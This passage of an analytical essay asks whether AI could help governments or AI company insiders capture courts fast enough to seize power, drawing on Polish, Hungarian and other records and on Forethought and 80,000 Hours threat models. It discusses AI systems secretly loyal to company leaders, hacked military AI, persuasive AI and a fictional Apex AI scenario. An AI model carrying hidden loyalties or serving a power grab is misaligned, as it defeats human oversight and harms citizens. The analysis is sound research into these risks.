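An excellent adviser might find a faster plan instead of speeding up a slow one, but that would help most where a leader has the power to act and doesn't know it. None of the four governments seems to have been in that position. Bukele's allies neutralized El Salvador's high court in a single sitting, but dismissing all the judges is hardly an obscure idea, and he lacked the deputies to do it until he won an election. Orbán had enough deputies to change any rule and chose not to dismiss all the judges.

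Persuasion is a better candidate, because persuasive AI might also speed up the steps that depend on consent. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson recalls a study in which AI scored at or near the top percentile of human commenters at changing the minds of users on a Reddit forum. He finds such results surprising. He expects strategic planning to improve later than coding, because it is hard to give an AI clear feedback on whether a political plan worked.

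A few changed minds can be decisive. Orbán's 2016 amendment against resettling refugees failed by two votes. But users of that forum had invited strangers to argue with them, whereas Poland's judges had sworn an oath and had reputations to protect. Government pressure had also made many of the judges more outspoken. It would be unwise to count on persuasion to shorten those 99 days of judicial review.

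Forethought also suggests that a head of state could avoid the need for consent by replacing officials with loyal AI systems, which it considers especially worrying in electoral commissions. Replacing staff this way could speed up the capture of oversight bodies, whose work depends on them. High court seats are harder to automate, since constitutions reserve them for people who must be nominated, elected and sworn in.

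AI could also help opposition lawyers file a challenge on the day a law passed, and help judges research rulings much faster than Poland's did. Judging by the public models of late 2026, both would be using tools only a month or two behind the best released model. The government would gain speed relative to the court only if it kept much better AI to itself. It could do that with unreleased models, but the advantage would have to last for the whole campaign.

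### Comparing the times with the windows

| Record | Months | Shortest test window that fits |
|---|---|---|
| El Salvador, from the new Assembly's first sitting | under 1 day | 1 month |
| Poland, if PiS's first law had stood | under 4 | 4 months |
| Poland, preparation instant and no fixed date | 6.9 | 7 months |
| Poland, preparation ten times faster and no fixed date | 7.5 | 12 months |
| Poland as it happened | 13 | 36 months |
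| Hungary, with only the wait for vacancies left | 19 | 36 months |
| Hungary as it happened | 34 | 36 months |
| Venezuela | 70 | none |
| Turkey's courts as a whole | 164 | none |

The only entry that fits a one-month window happened without AI and required a two-thirds majority in parliament. The fastest of the four countries fits the seven-month window with about three days to spare, but that relies on assumptions that err in the argument's favor. The argument looks stronger at 12 months, because preparation would have to go only about 1.2 times as fast, but a fixed date remains an obstacle.

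All these times start on the day a government took office or, for El Salvador, the day it gained its majority, but a window would open whenever the technology was ready. If that happened at a random point in a four-year electoral cycle, the chance of a national election during the window would be the window's length divided by 48 months, or about 15 percent for a seven-month window and 25 percent for a 12-month one. Insiders who needed a new parliament would probably run out of time before voters had elected it.

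The times also describe the court that strikes down laws, not the one that would try insiders for fraud or hacking. In Poland those cases would end in the Supreme Court, which PiS failed to control in 96 months. A friendly chief prosecutor would protect insiders sooner than a friendly court, and the record on prosecutors does support the argument. PiS controlled the prosecution service after three months, and Orbán's government controlled Hungary's after six, so both takeovers would fit a seven-month window without AI. In the United States, an allied president could pardon federal crimes in a day, although a pardon would not stop state prosecutors or civil suits.

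Forethought thinks that a government could gain a lead of "many years" by merging AI development into one project, and that a company far enough ahead could extend a temporary advantage by buying up chips or lobbying for limits on its competitors. A 36-month window, long enough to capture courts at Poland's or Hungary's pace, would therefore probably require the government's help.

### Insiders without an office

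Chávez, Erdoğan, Orbán and Kaczyński each led a movement that had won an election, so they could propose laws, fill posts and claim a mandate. People who run an AI company can do none of this. Most of the steps in the Polish table were votes or appointments, and technical skill doesn't give a company the right to cast those votes or make those appointments.

Davidson draws the same distinction. A head of state removes checks "in plain sight" and can claim a legitimate reason for each step, so there is nothing to expose. Company leaders who planned to take power through AI systems secretly loyal to them would have to hide that loyalty from employees, auditors and customers, perhaps for years. A new testing method could reveal it long after the company had sold the system. The loyalty would also have to survive in hundreds of military systems that other contractors had helped build. But a company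 has exclusive access to its newest models by default, while a president would have to intervene heavily to get exclusive access.

Few companies are known to have seized a state. Davidson mentions an American fruit company that arranged a coup in a poor country, but knows of no arms manufacturer that has tried one. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, though he calls the number "very made up".

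An alliance between officeholders, who have legal authority, and insiders, who have the technology, is the obvious route, but the two sides would not be equal partners. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot about how AI could concentrate power. An opinion piece in the Miami Herald describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which OpenAI gets the government contracts if it drops safety provisions and Anthropic keeps them. A government that can play suppliers off against each other has less reason to share power with any of them, though its leverage would shrink if one company pulled far ahead.

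Such an alliance could also break down, as Chávez's and Erdoğan's did. Insiders who expected protection from judges chosen by an allied president would not learn whether those judges were loyal to them or to the president until the president and the company wanted different things.

Forethought treats backsliding, in which a leader dismantles checks while in office, as one of several routes to seizing power. Four others rely on military AI: systems built to obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, hacked systems, and weapons that a small group builds in secret. Forethought adds that AI could also make conventional coups and backsliding easier. In its example of backsliding, a head of state takes over all AI development, uses it to win landslide elections and prosecute opponents selectively, and finally dissolves the legislature.

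The time it takes to capture a court hardly matters when someone seizes power by military force, because soldiers, or machines that replace them, can close a courthouse in an afternoon. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and none of the plotters had to wait for judges to leave office. This objection is strong if militaries hand over enough force to autonomous systems, which Forethought says depends on AI much more advanced than that of 2025. But it doesn't support the argument about courts, because an army protects its commander from judges however quickly AI could help to capture a court.

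### Gaining power without a seizure

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report, considers seizures of power less central than Davidson does. She told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that she worries more about wealth, control of information and a softer kind of influence. Elections could continue while biased AI systems shaped the choice of candidates and voters chose whoever promised the best handouts. She argues that existing checks were developed over centuries to work at human speed, and that people with vast AI workforces might go around them.

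A made-up scenario in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* shows how little courts might matter, because AI executives gain power without any judge losing a seat. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research, and rivals follow within months. The US government puts all AI development under a nine-member council on which Apex gets three seats. By 2032 AI companies supply most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block an Apex merger, but the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal is dropped. By 2035 the executives could take over the council openly but don't need to.

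Hadshar's evidence that a government might stop needing its citizens comes from oil states. She puts oil at about 90 percent of state revenue in Equatorial Guinea, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 30 percent in Norway, where democracy is healthy. These three rough figures fit her view that depending on one source of money damages democracy. They fit equally well with another explanation, which she accepts as possible, that the strong institutions Norway had before it found oil protected its democracy.

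The profile also lists reasons why power might stay distributed. Competition could keep good AI in many hands, a feedback loop in AI research could die out, and people who feared that an AI might turn on them would hesitate to use it to seize power. The close race of autumn 2026 fits the first reason.

Gradual concentration does not need a window of decisive advantage, so the comparison of months cannot refute it. But the slower it is, the more time courts have to act. The Apex scenario takes six years, and the case against Google reached a ruling in less than four. The scenario therefore requires that nobody brought a similar case against Apex, or that the company ignored the result. Hadshar answers that people might not understand what was happening in time to object. She also asks how a supreme court will analyze information in 10 or 20 years, since judges who rely on a company's AI to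 sort evidence could be misled without being replaced.

### How long protection has to last

Even if a court were captured within the window, its judges would have to remain loyal for years, under whatever government came next, because insiders would need to stay safe after their rivals caught up.

Hungary had a captured court for 13 years, and Péter Magyar's government removed the court's president in less than four months. Anyone who had depended on that president for safety would have lost it then, long after the decision that put them at risk.

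Poland gives the other side some support by showing that a captured court can outlast the government that captured it. Judges from the PiS years remained a majority on the tribunal until 2026, more than two years after the party left office. But the tribunal did not protect everyone. Prosecutors accused Marcin Romanowski, a former deputy justice minister under PiS, of misusing money from a state fund, which he denies. In December 2024 he avoided arrest by obtaining asylum in Hungary. PiS appointees still controlled the tribunal but not the prosecution service, and his safety came to depend on Orbán, who lost power 16 months later.

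The strongest reply is that AI could make control last. The 80,000 Hours profile argues that strikes and uprisings would lose their force if machines did all the work and fighting, and that a government run by AI could preserve a leader's aims after death. That would require AI far more capable than today's, controlled by a group that had already replaced the people it depended on. If the group lost a lead of a few months before then, its opponents would have equally good AI, and it would need ordinary sources of power to stay in control.

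Some leaders have kept control of courts without AI. Venezuela's government controlled its high court for 21 years, until Nicolás Maduro was captured. Unlike Orbán and PiS, Maduro did not let his opponents win national elections and take power, so he kept control of the court for as long as he held office.
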